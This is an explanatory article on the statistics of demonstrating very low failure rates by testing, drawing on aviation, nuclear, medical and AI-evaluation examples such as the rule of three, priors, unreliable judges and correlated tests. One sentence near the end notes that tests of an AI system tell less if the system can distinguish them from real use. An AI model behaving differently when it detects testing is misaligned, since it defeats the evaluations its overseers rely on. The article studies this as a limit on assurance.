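# Why testing alone cannot demonstrate very low failure rates, in software, driverless cars, people and AI

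## What it means to demonstrate a failure rate

A failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of use, such as an hour of flight, a mile of driving or a decision. Engineers and regulators use failure rates to state how safe a machine has to be. They ask for very low rates for machines that can kill many people at once, such as roughly one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for a critical system on a civil airliner. The most direct way to check a failure rate is to run the machine and count its failures. But a machine close to that standard will almost certainly get through any test of practical length without failing, and so will many machines that are much worse. Researchers in software reliability worked out the consequences in the 1980s and early 1990s, mostly for aircraft and nuclear power stations. The same arithmetic applies to driverless cars, and to people and AI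 systems whose decisions can do serious harm.

### Achieving a low rate and demonstrating it

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, split the procurement of a safety-critical computer into three tasks: deciding how dependable it must be, building it to that standard, and gaining confidence that it meets the standard. The limit on testing affects the third task. Some systems do achieve very low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which ran complex software and reportedly had no more than three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. The evidence for that came from very many copies in service. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, distinguishes finding out after deployment that a system was very reliable from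 claiming it beforehand, when a regulator has to decide.

At the end of the 1980s, the Paris transit operator RATP introduced SACEM, its first software-based train control system, on line A of its network. Tests on site revealed unsafe behaviour after the validation stage had ended. A group of software experts then tried to prove mathematically, by hand, that the program was correct, and they found and fixed safety bugs that the test campaigns had missed. RATP detected no unsafe behaviour in the following 26 years, according to *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2016). SACEM may well have achieved a very low failure rate, but this record can demonstrate only a more modest one. Twenty-six years is about 228,000 hours, so even a hundred trains running day and night would have accumulated only some 23 million hours. That is good evidence about failure rates near one in a million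 hours, but very weak evidence about rates near one in a billion.

The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has a computer system that must shut the reactor down in an emergency. The original target was that it should fail no more than once in 10,000 emergencies. By Littlewood's account, the experts who weighed the evidence agreed that it supported a figure of one in 1,000, but not one in 10,000. A fresh look at the safety of the whole plant then showed that one in 1,000 was enough. The official figure changed because the evidence could not support the original target, not because anyone had found that the software was worse than that.

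### Why a program has a failure rate at all

A program has a failure rate because chance determines which inputs it receives. The program itself does not corrode or crack under load as a metal part does. Butler and Finelli acknowledge in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that any faults are in the program from the first day, and that in that sense it is simply correct or incorrect.

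Suppose a program controlling a valve fails whenever the pressure reading falls in a certain narrow range while a second sensor is restarting, and never otherwise. When this will next happen depends on the plant, and nobody can predict it. Engineers often contrast "random" failures of hardware with "systematic" failures of design, and Littlewood thinks the contrast misleads people into believing that design faults need no probabilities. "Systematic" means that the fault causes a failure whenever the triggering input arrives, but the time of its arrival is still uncertain. In practice, the same input may even seem to cause a failure only some of the time, because some software failures also depend on what other programs on the same computer are doing.

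A program's failure rate depends on both the program and its surroundings. The same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another because it handles different work at each. The mix of situations that a system meets in real use is called its operational profile.

Butler and Finelli turn this picture into a simple model. Let p be the chance that any one input triggers a failure. The chance that n inputs in a row pass without a failure is then (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Control programs commonly handle 10 to 100 inputs a second, so n grows fast and p has to be tiny. At 10 inputs a second, a rate of one failure in a billion hours leaves room for only one bad input in about 36 trillion. When p is so small and n so large, the long product is almost exactly equal to a shorter expression:

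P(no failure in time t) = exp(−λt)

Here λ is the failure rate, which equals p times the number of inputs per hour, and exp is the exponential function. This is the constant-rate model, and failures that follow it form a Poisson process. With a failure rate of one per 1,000 hours, a machine has a 90% chance of running for 100 hours without a failure and a 37% chance of running for 1,000.

The model is memoryless, so if λ really is one per 1,000 hours, a machine that has just run for a year without failing is no safer in the next hour than it was in its first. But that year can change an observer's opinion of λ, and all reasoning from test results relies on such changes of opinion.

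The model also assumes that the failure rate stays constant, which makes the tester's job easier. If the rate varied, Butler and Finelli point out, the tester would have to estimate it separately for each moment of a mission, which would take even more testing. A program's faults may also depend on one another, with one fault hiding a second. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this hardly matters when only the time to the first failure is of interest, as is usually the case for a system that must not fail.

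### Exposure, demands, confidence and priors

Exposure is the amount of operation observed. Ten aircraft that fly 500 hours each provide 5,000 hours of exposure. If a make of radio fails on average twice in that much flying, its failure rate is two per 5,000 hours, or 0.0004 per hour.

An hourly rate suits a system that works all the time. For a system that mostly waits, engineers use the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it fails on one occasion when it has to act. The Sizewell figures are probabilities of failure on demand. A smoke alarm that stays silent in one fire out of 200 has a probability of failure on demand of 0.005, regardless of how many years pass between fires.

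The choice of unit can matter a good deal. Flight controls are most likely to fail at take-off and landing, so Littlewood and Strigini suggest that a rate per flight may describe the danger better than a rate per hour.

The remaining terms concern what to infer about λ, which is always unknown. A confidence level is a property of a procedure for setting limits. If a laboratory tests hundreds of kinds of switch and publishes an upper limit on each kind's failure rate, using a procedure with a confidence level of 95%, then in the long run at least 19 out of 20 of its limits will hold. People very often misread this as a 95% probability that the limit for one particular kind of switch holds. Littlewood and Strigini find the idea of a confidence level "rather contrived", since it refers to a set of experiments that nobody has carried out.

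They prefer to start from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what someone believes about the failure rate before the test, and then update it with the results. Suppose two engineers watch the same program run for 1,000 hours without a failure. Before the test, one expected about one failure per 1,000 hours and the other about one per 100,000, and neither was very confident. In the standard calculation, with a prior of the form that Littlewood and Strigini use, the first engineer's expected rate drops by half, to one per 2,000 hours, while the second engineer's falls only slightly, to one per 101,000. Their estimates still differ by a factor of about 50 because they started from different priors.

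### Where one in a billion comes from

The best-known requirement, fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour), goes back to Concorde. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for aircraft makers, recounts the history. In the 1960s the British aviation authority estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours. (A 100-year life lasts about 876,000 hours, the International Federation of Airworthiness notes.) The authority estimated that the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these accidents, and concluded that all the systems together should cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million flight hours.

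Checking that total by adding up every hazard proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible system failures that could destroy it. It divided the allowance of one in 10 million equally among them, which gave each a limit of one in a billion.

The figure is thus a share of a budget, and the numbers used to derive it were all round. European regulators gave the same accident rate and the same one-tenth share in an older advisory text, *AMJ 25.1309*. The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982 and has kept the values because it considers the safety of aircraft in service acceptable. It tightened the underlying regulations in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), in force since September 26, 2024, but the new guidance did not change the values.

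The FAA does not treat the number as a goal for the accident rate, and meeting it is not enough for approval, because no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability. Manufacturers calculate the number largely from the failure rates of parts, rather than by flying an aircraft for billions of hours. For complex systems, the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible and lets manufacturers rely on a disciplined development process to keep design errors out. Littlewood and Strigini note that the requirement, as people usually quote it, excludes software faults.

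A requirement of no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours is reasonable because a fleet flies so many hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, in which a system that just meets the requirement has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically somewhere in the fleet. This assumes that each aircraft flies about 3,300 hours a year, or nine hours a day, for a fleet total of about 100 million hours. The 10% applies to only one of the supposed hundred possible system failures. If all hundred occurred at the maximum allowed rate, the fleet could expect ten catastrophes in its lifetime. If the requirement were a hundred times looser, the fleet could expect ten catastrophes from a single cause.

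The same defence does not work for the most extreme figure in this literature, a failure probability below 10⁻¹² per hour, which Littlewood and Strigini say was required of a processor for urban trains. That is one failure in 114 million years of running. At that rate, the chance of even one failure among a thousand trains running continuously for 30 years would be about 1 in 4,000. Perhaps this figure too was a small share of some larger budget, but Littlewood and Strigini do not name the system or explain the number. In 2000 Littlewood wrote only that it had come up in connection with some railway applications. The aviation figure is better to reason with because its origin is on record.

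### Three bands, and the question

Butler and Finelli sort failure rates into bands, which are easier to picture as the average time between failures of one machine running continuously.

| Reliability | Failures per hour | Average time between failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | more than 10⁻³ | less than six weeks |
| Moderate | 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷ | six weeks to about 1,100 years |
| Ultra-high | less than 10⁻⁷ | more than about 1,100 years |

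The failure rate that aviation requires is 100 times lower than the threshold for the ultra-high band, as are the rates that manufacturers calculate and submit for their equipment. There is no corresponding number for the pilots who operate that equipment, because the FAA does not currently consider it feasible to quantify the probability of crew errors. It instead assesses whether the crew can recognise the problem and whether the workload is reasonable.

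To demonstrate a failure rate, we need to know what a test of a given length, with a given number of failures, allows us to claim about that rate. The formula contains only a rate and a time, so it is the same for a program, a car, a person or an AI system. Anything with fixed weaknesses that meets situations at random will fail at some rate. But people learn and get tired, and a company can replace an AI model overnight, so we have to check in each case whether the rate stays constant long enough to measure.

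## How much a run of tests without failure can show

Suppose a tester gives a system n demands, independent of one another, and it handles all of them correctly. If its probability of failure on demand is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Nobody knows p, but the tester can work out which values of p would have made the result unlikely. By the usual convention, testers rule out a value if a system with that value would get through the whole test less than 5% of the time. The borderline value satisfies

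(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The top of this fraction is −2.996, and for small p the bottom is almost exactly −p, so

n ≈ 3/p

If a system handles n demands without a failure, the upper limit on its failure probability per demand is about 3/n at a confidence level of 95%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Ruling out a failure probability of one in 1,000 or worse therefore takes about 3,000 demands without a failure. The same rule applies to a system that runs continuously and fails at a constant rate λ, because the probability of no failure in time t, exp(−λt), falls to 0.05 when t is about 3/λ.

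The rule of three is a good approximation even for short tests. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, used the exact formula to decide how many under-age faces to show to software that estimates shoppers' ages. For failure probabilities of 5%, 0.5% and 0.2%, they got 58.4, 597.6 and 1,496.3 faces, compared with 60, 600 and 1,500 from the rule of three. They treat the result as a rule of thumb because it assumes that every face is equally hard to classify, and a 17-year-old is much easier to mistake for an adult than a 12-year-old. The formula still holds if the tester draws the faces at random from the real mix of customers, since p is then the average over that mix.

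Doctors meet the same problem when a treatment has done no harm so far. The rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, and regulators now tell drug companies in their guidance to apply it to side effects that never occurred in their trials. As keyhole surgery spread in the 1990s, surgeons reported series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that a short series proves little. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without cutting a bile duct has ruled out only risks above about 3%.

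For very low failure rates the numbers become absurd.

| Failure rate to rule out, per demand or per hour | Failure-free demands or hours needed | Time for one machine, if the unit is hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻² | 300 | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 years |
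| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

Even a whole fleet flies too few hours to show that a critical system meets the permitted failure rate. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies 100 million hours in 30 years, by which time the aircraft are ready for scrap. If the system never failed in those hours, the airlines could claim an upper limit of three failures in 100 million hours, which is still 30 times the permitted rate.

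Accepting a lower confidence level does not shorten the test enough to make it practical at the 10⁻⁹ level. The multiplier falls from 3 to 2.3 at 90% confidence and to 0.69 at 50%, so even a claim made with 50% confidence would require 79,000 years of failure-free running.

A manufacturer can also fail the test with a system that meets the target. A system with a failure rate of exactly one in a billion hours has a 95% chance of failing at least once in three billion hours, and so of not passing. To have a 90% chance of passing, a system would need a failure rate about 28 times lower than the one the test is meant to establish.

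Using the upper limit as a cautious estimate of the failure rate can make a different risk look too small. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives an example from Smith's own family. An experimental programme had screened about 13,000 newborns for metabolic disorders, all with correct negative results, when Smith's daughter Casey became the first to test positive. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the false-alarm rate at 3 in 13,000. Using that figure as the rate gives Casey only about a 2% chance of having the disorder, while a prior that reflects what medical experts knew about the test gives about 5%. The upper limit makes the disorder look less likely because a higher false-alarm rate means a positive result is more likely to be wrong.

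### If a failure does occur

A single failure raises the total required from 3 billion hours to 4.74 billion (541,000 years for one machine), and a second raises it to 6.30 billion (719,000 years). The multipliers 3.00, 4.74 and 6.30 are expected numbers of failures. A Poisson process with these expected numbers has a 5% chance of producing no failures, at most one and at most two, respectively. *Statistics* (2026), a reference chapter for particle physicists, tabulates the multipliers up to ten events, where the multiplier is 16.96. With ten failures, the upper limit is only 1.7 times the observed rate, so a record with some failures gives a much tighter estimate than one with none, but takes far longer to collect.

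A tester cannot simply extend the test after each failure and still claim 95% confidence. A system that fails at exactly the borderline rate has a 5% chance of passing at 3.00 billion hours. A second chance at 4.74 billion hours raises its overall probability of passing to 7.6%, and a third at 6.30 billion raises it to 9.4%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem, that developers may keep checking their results and stop when they like them. It gives a limit that remains valid whenever they stop. The limit is on the probability that the next run will show a kind of failure nobody has yet observed, but the same branch of statistics can supply such limits for ordinary failure rates.

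Testers of safety-critical software often cannot continue with the same program after a failure. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, note that it is common to demand the removal of every known fault. The programmers must then find and repair the fault, which gives the tester a different program. The hours of testing before the repair are evidence about the old program. They are also some evidence about the new one if the repair was sound, but there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make it. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in a repair except another long run without failure. A strict tester would count only the hours after the repair.

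### Butler and Finelli's million years

Butler and Finelli arrive at an even longer time than 340,000 years. In their example, a system is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a 10-hour mission. This is equivalent to one failure in 10 billion hours, a requirement ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. They calculate the average wait for the first failure of a system that just meets this requirement. If n copies run side by side, the wait is 10 billion hours divided by n.

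| Copies on test | Expected wait for the first failure |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

The rule of three instead gives the length of a run without failure needed to rule out a failure rate higher than the required one. For the same requirement, this is three times the average wait for a first failure. Applied to Butler and Finelli's mission, the rule would give 30 billion hours, or 3.4 million years. Butler and Finelli's own figure is higher than 340,000 years only because their requirement is stricter.

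A tester who did wait for one failure would learn little from it, because the waiting time varies so much. One time in 20, the first failure comes before 5% of the average wait has passed, and one time in 20 it takes more than three times the average. In an appendix, Butler and Finelli try to distinguish a system that meets the requirement from one that fails ten times as often, allowing a 5% risk of rejecting the good system. If the test ends at the first failure, the tester will accept the bad system about 60% of the time. Waiting for three failures cuts this to about 1%, but takes 30 billion hours of testing on average, or 342 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

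The tester could stop sooner than that. Butler and Finelli's rule is to reject the system if the third failure comes within 8.18 billion hours of combined running, so the tester can accept it once it has run that long with fewer than three failures. With 10,000 copies this takes at most 93 years, and the correction barely weakens their argument. They add that fault-tolerant computers are so expensive that a tester can rarely afford more than ten. Copies of the software alone are cheap, but they add exposure only if each receives different inputs, because copies given the same inputs will generally succeed or fail together.

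### Starting from a prior

These calculations ignore whatever the tester knew beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini take it into account by describing the observer's belief about the failure rate λ with a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves with two parameters, a and b. The observer's expected failure rate is a/b. One can think of a as a number of failures and of b as a number of hours, as though the observer had already watched the system for b hours and seen a failures. Real testing simply adds to both, so after t₀ hours without a failure the parameters are a and b + t₀. The probability that the system will run for a further t hours without failing is then

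P(no failure in the next t hours) = [(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)]ᵃ

For an observer who knows nothing, the obvious choice would be to set both a and b to zero. Unfortunately, this breaks down when the test produces no failures, because the probabilities no longer add up to a finite total. Littlewood and Strigini instead give equal weight to every possible failure rate (a = 1, b = 0), and the formula becomes very simple:

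P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, this observer gives the system a 99% chance of running for another 10 hours, a 50% chance of another 1,000 and a 0.1% chance of another million. However long the system has run without failing, the observer gives it a 50% chance of running that long again. The observer would have to watch a billion hours without a failure, or 114,000 years, before giving the system a 50% chance of running for another billion.

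With this equal-weight prior, the observer will also be 95% sure that λ is below 3/t₀, as in the rule of three. *Statistics* points out that the match is a numerical coincidence and warns against treating the prior as anyone's reasonable belief. The prior gives as much weight to rates between 1,000 and 1,001 failures per hour as to rates between zero and one. Littlewood and Strigini also call it rather unrealistic.

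No other prior is neutral either. Winkler and colleagues consider a new contrast agent for X-ray examinations that has caused no serious reaction in its first 167 patients. The equal-weight prior gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the risk, as does the rule of three. Other priors that statisticians use to express ignorance give lower limits, and some priors from the same family of curves give limits arbitrarily close to zero. The choice of prior can determine the answer when there have been no failures, although it makes little difference when there is plenty of data.

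Winkler and colleagues conclude that people should include what they really know in the prior. The old contrast agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, so they take this as the expected risk of the new one and assume that they are 95% sure it is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the expected risk drops to 0.022% and the upper limit to 0.11%. That drop is suspiciously large for such a small trial, because even if the new agent were exactly as dangerous as the old one, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no reaction in 167 patients. It is so large because the curve they fitted to their two assumptions puts about two-thirds of its weight on risks below one in a million. Few doctors would say they believed that before the trial. So a prior can have a modest-looking average and upper limit and still largely determine the conclusion.

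In a related software example from Littlewood and Strigini, an observer wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a program has an even chance of lasting a million hours. One prior that allows this has a = 0.11 and b = 837.2, but under that prior the chance was already 45.8% before the test, which raised it to 50%. Under another, with a = 0.5 and b = 332,333, the test raised it from 49.9% to 50%.

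Their two examples make the argument look somewhat stronger than it is. If b is only one hour and a is just above 0.1, the same test raises the chance from 25% to 50%, which is a real gain. This observer suspects that the program will either fail soon or last almost forever, and passing the test makes early failure much less likely. But even this observer must already give the untested program a one-in-four chance of running for more than a century.

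The limit does not depend on the gamma distribution. A program with a failure rate of one in a million per hour will pass a 1,000-hour test 99.9% of the time, and one with a rate of one in a billion will pass 99.9999% of the time. Since both nearly always pass, a pass barely changes the odds an observer gives to one rate over the other. A failure-free test of length t₀ is good evidence against rates well above 1/t₀, but to believe the rate is far below that, the observer needs other grounds, such as a mathematical proof or the record of similar systems.

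### Running the tests faster

Software can be tested faster than real time if its inputs normally arrive slowly, because a computer can then work through a year's worth of them in much less than a year. Engineers who want to know how long a bearing will last use a different method, running it under a heavier load than it will ever carry. That method does not work for software, because failures come from particular combinations of events and there is usually no load to increase.

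Butler and Finelli calculate how much time this could save. Let K be the number of inputs the system receives per hour of real use, and R the time in hours it takes to test one input. Then an hour of real use takes R × K hours to test. They vary K while keeping R at a tenth of a second and the requirement at the same one failure in a billion 10-hour missions.

| Inputs in real use | Expected testing time until the first failure |
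| --- | --- |
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per second | 114,000 years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

The objection therefore holds for a sufficiently slow system. A run without failure long enough for the rule of three would take three times as long as the table shows, but that is still only four years for a system with one input a day, and several computers could share the work. Butler and Finelli accept this but do not think it helps with the systems they care about. The tester cannot choose K, and a digital flight control system needs at least about ten inputs a second. Slow systems also tend to do more computing for each input, so R usually grows as K shrinks.

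Their tenth of a second per input looks very long by today's standards, though. Three billion hours at ten inputs a second is about 10¹⁴ inputs. If a modern processor could work through one control step in a microsecond, a thousand processors would finish in 30 hours. Simulated testing might also be practical for nuclear protection systems, since they have to act only in rare emergencies. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, mention that the proposed British version of the EPR reactor required a protection system with a probability of failure on demand no worse than 10⁻⁹. Showing this would take three billion simulated emergencies. If each computer ran one a second, a thousand computers would need five weeks.

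Looking back at their paper after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini concede that fast, cheap computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. They also object to readers who thought they had set a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ on demand, beyond which no software could be validated. They had meant to show how much failure-free operation each claim requires, and to let readers judge whether that much was practical. Once enough tests can be run, other doubts limit confidence in the results, and they name two: whether the test harness (the equipment and software that feed the system its inputs) and the test oracle (whatever decides if an output is right) can be trusted.

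A flight control program moves the control surfaces, the aircraft responds, and the response becomes part of the program's next input. To test the program on a thousand processors, the harness must also simulate the aircraft and the air around it on those processors, accurately and just as fast. Butler and Finelli's calculation also treats each input as a separate trial, although they acknowledge that a fault can corrupt a program's internal state and cause a wrong output only later. Billions of short runs from a fresh start could miss a fault that causes a failure only after a month of continuous running.

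### Judging the answers

In every test, a person or program must check whether the system's answer was right. Butler and Finelli observe that this often takes much longer than producing the answer, so testing may be slower than real time. A person who spent one second checking each of three billion answers would need 95 years, working nonstop. A long test therefore needs an automatic checker, which can itself make mistakes.

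If the judge notices only a fraction s of failures, n passes in a row support an upper limit of 3/(n × s) on the failure rate instead of 3/n. A judge that misses half of all failures therefore doubles the number of passes needed for the same limit, which is tolerable. It is much worse if the judge cannot detect a whole class of failures, because the statistical guarantee then excludes that class, however long the test. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) gives an example from security testing, in which one program feeds random inputs to another to find weaknesses. A tool that detects memory errors will report a buffer overflow, but it may treat an input that gives an attacker forbidden privileges as normal behaviour.

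Whatever decides if a test passed may also share a mistake with the system being tested. *TinyMonOS* (2026) describes an operating system that AI wrote in full, along with the compiler used to build it. One of the compiler's multiplication instructions was broken. A test that should have exposed this wrote values into an array and read them back. It kept passing because it used the same wrong formula to locate each value when writing and reading. The test program silently skipped another test, which had no expected result on file. None of the automatic checks caught these testing flaws.

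There is some evidence that automatic judges are too lenient more often than too strict. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of 83 studies in which language models wrote the checks, found that 38 reported checks that were too weak or missing, while 11 reported checks so strict that they rejected correct behaviour. The review cautions that researchers may not report each problem as often as it happens. Overly strict checks are also easier to notice, because people investigate false alarms but not false passes, so the real imbalance is probably larger.

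A tester can measure the judge's errors and correct for them. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) both do this for language models that grade other language models. In the version in *Boundedly Bad Judges*, human experts label a small set of answers, the automatic judge labels the same set and a much larger one, and the comparison shows how often the judge catches real failures and how often it raises false alarms. The failure rate that the judge reports is then

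reported rate = (share of failures caught × true rate) + (share of false alarms × (1 − true rate))

and one can solve this for the true rate. It works well if the system fails a few times in a hundred. But suppose the true rate is one in a million and the judge wrongly flags one correct answer in a thousand. It will then report about 1,001 failures per million answers, against 1,000 for a perfect system. To detect the difference, one would have to know the false-alarm rate to within a tenth of a percent of its value, which would take millions of expert labels at the very least.

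People can remove the false alarms by checking every answer that the judge flags. For a billion answers that is a million checks, which is a lot of work but possible. The missed failures are harder to deal with because they are hidden among the passes. To show directly that fewer than one pass in a billion is actually a failure, experts would have to check three billion passes and find no failures. This is the same problem as before, except that experts are slower than the judge.

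The practical alternative is to plant known faults and count how many the checks catch. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes an experiment that planted defects in the judges themselves, which were the scoring programs for two parts of a benchmark for AI agents and for a third, artificial set of tasks. A suite of eight checks detected all seven classes of defect and 56 of the 63 combinations of defect and target, and left six more unresolved. This is a good result, but 63 planted defects are too few to support a claim of a miss rate near one in a million, and people can plant only the kinds of defect they have thought of.

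Doubts of this kind limit what a long simulated test can establish. Suppose an engineer has simulated three billion hours without a failure and is 99% sure that both the harness and the judge worked. If either did not, the result means nothing, and the true failure rate might be, for instance, one in 100,000 hours. That 1% chance alone adds one failure in 10 million hours, or 100 times the target, to the engineer's expected failure rate. Simulating another three billion hours would not reduce this amount. To bring it down to the target, the engineer would have to be 99.99% sure that the harness and the judge worked.

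## Whether the tests resemble real use

Even with a perfect harness and a perfect judge, the rule of three gives a valid limit only if the test situations come from the operational profile, the result of one test does not help predict the result of another, and the system and its surroundings stay the same. These conditions rarely hold exactly, and a small departure can matter far more than the number of tests.

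### Situations missing from the tests

Suppose that a system always fails in one kind of situation, which makes up one in 10,000 of the situations it meets in real use, and that the testers never thought of it. If the system passed a million tests, the testers would conclude from the rule of three that its failure probability is below 3 in a million, when it is actually 100 in a million. Another ten million tests of the same sort would lower the limit but would not make the system any better. If the testers had drawn their situations at random from real use, they would have had a 95% chance of finding the fault within 30,000 tests.

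If a share d of real use lies outside what the tests cover, the system might fail every time in that share, so the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 3/n to about 3/n + d. To claim less than one failure in a billion demands, a tester must therefore know that fewer than one real situation in a billion is of a kind the tests left out. Confirming this by watching real use would mean observing three billion situations, so the tester has to argue from knowledge of what can happen to the system.

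Nuclear engineers are better able than most to make tests resemble real use. In *A Critical-System Assurance Manifesto*, a mailing-list discussion, Bishop explains that a plant's safety analysis estimates how often each kind of incident will call on the protection system, and that testers use the same mix. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) reports that Sizewell B's protection system went through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a failure probability of one in 1,000 demands. If all 5,000 succeed, that is enough for 99% confidence that the probability is no higher.

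The estimated frequencies may be wrong, however. Bishop and Povyakalo calculate the effect for a system that passes 3,000 tests, divided among five classes of emergency in proportion to their expected frequency. The rarest class is expected to make up 0.2% of emergencies, so it gets only six tests. If the expected frequencies are right, the upper limit on the failure probability is 0.1%. If the rarest class really makes up 10.2% of emergencies, the limit is 4%, or 40 times as high. This is because passing six tests doesn't rule out a 39% failure rate in that class, and 39% of 10.2% is 4%.

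The remedy requires fairly few extra tests. With 300 extra tests of the rarest class, the worst case is only a little over twice the original limit. It still exceeds the limit because the error could affect another class instead. With 300 extra tests of every class, the original limit holds wherever the error lies. But extra tests protect only against wrong frequencies for classes that someone has listed, so they would not have helped in the example of the situation that nobody thought of.

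*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) applies similar reasoning to the parts of a program. Suppose a program has two branches of equal length, and testers send 99% of the inputs down one of them. If real use then divides evenly between the branches, the worst-case failure rate is 17 times higher than in the tests. If testers had used both branches equally, the worst-case failure rate would be the same however real use divided. Bishop doubts that testers can spread inputs this evenly in real programs, because of loops, shared subroutines and connected decisions. In the paper's field data, a commercial telephone switch suddenly became less reliable after about five weeks of use. Bishop suggests that this may have been when field trials ended and full operation began.

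The Ariane 5 rocket broke up on its first flight in 1996 because of a change in operational profile. Software that had worked on Ariane 4 could not handle the new rocket's trajectory. Similarly, a driverless car's record may not carry over to new types of road, and tests of an AI system are less informative if the system can distinguish them from real use.

### When one result predicts the next

A program that has just failed is often more likely than usual to fail again. The inputs to a control program change gradually, so they may stay for a while in the range that triggers a fault, and a failure may also corrupt the program's memory. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a simple model of this. Let p be the probability of failure on demand, and r the probability that one failure directly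 follows another. Then

P(n tests without failure) = (1 − p) × [1 − (1 − r)p / (1 − p)]ⁿ⁻¹

If r equals p, a failure has no effect on the next result, and the formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ. If r is 0.9, failures come in bursts of ten on average, and a tester needs about ten times as many clean tests to support the same limit, which is burdensome but tolerable. If r is 1, every result repeats the first one, and the chance of a clean record is 1 − p however long the test lasts. A system that fails on one demand in 10,000 would then have a 99.99% chance of passing a billion tests.

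Few real systems behave like that, but a flaw shared by a whole series of tests can have much the same effect. The tests may all be too easy, or the judge may be unable to see the relevant kind of failure. Salako and Zhao therefore let the assessor doubt independence without rejecting it. They consider every prior that fits the few beliefs the assessor has stated, and report the lowest confidence that any such prior gives.

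One example is a nuclear protection system that should fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, the target for a hard-wired backup system at Sizewell B. Three assessors start out 60%, 63% and 83% confident that the system meets this target. Each thinks there is a 5% chance that successive results tend to repeat and a 5% chance that they tend to alternate. As tests pass without failure, the worst-case confidence at first rises almost as it would if the results were independent. It then peaks and falls towards zero, whereas with independent results it would keep rising towards certainty.

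Confidence declines because even a good system with a few faults should eventually fail if the tests are independent. The longer the clean record, the more likely it seems that the results are repeating. The worst case makes the harsh assumption that this happens only in systems that miss the target. If repetition is equally likely in good and bad systems, confidence eventually falls only to about where it started, but that still means the assessor has learned nothing from the tests.

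Salako and Zhao show in a second paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), that a very small doubt about whether tests are independent can be enough to ruin a reliability claim. Suppose an assessor is 70% sure that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and the system then passes 100,000 tests. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the worst-case upper limit on the failure rate, at 99% confidence, is 4.7 in 100,000. If the assessor allows a 0.35% chance that results tend to repeat, the limit is one in ten, about 2,000 times higher.

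The limit jumps because 99% confidence allows only 1% of doubt. A system that fails once in 100,000 demands has a 37% chance of passing 100,000 independent tests, so the weight of the favourable belief shrinks from 70% to 26%. A system whose results always repeat will probably pass all the tests if it passes the first, so the 0.35% hardly shrinks. It now makes up about 1.3% of the remaining weight, above the 1% allowed.

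The damage is much smaller if the system may have no faults at all, because a perfect system passes every test. For an assessor who is 70% sure of perfection, Salako and Zhao's formula gives a limit of 3.7 in 100,000 under independence and about 4.4 in 100,000 with the same 0.35% doubt. But if the doubt is 5%, the assessor's worst-case confidence that the system meets the target of one in 10,000 can never exceed about 93%, because no number of passed tests can distinguish a perfect system from a bad one that the tests are unable to catch.

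A few failures can strengthen the evidence from testing. A mixture of successes and failures rules out the extreme possibility that every result simply repeats the one before. A recorded failure also shows that the tests can provoke at least one kind of failure and that the judge can recognise it. Worst-case confidence can then approach certainty as more tests pass, provided that the assessor did not start with too strong a belief that the results depend on one another. But each failure still lengthens the test, and the benefit disappears if the failure leads to a repair.

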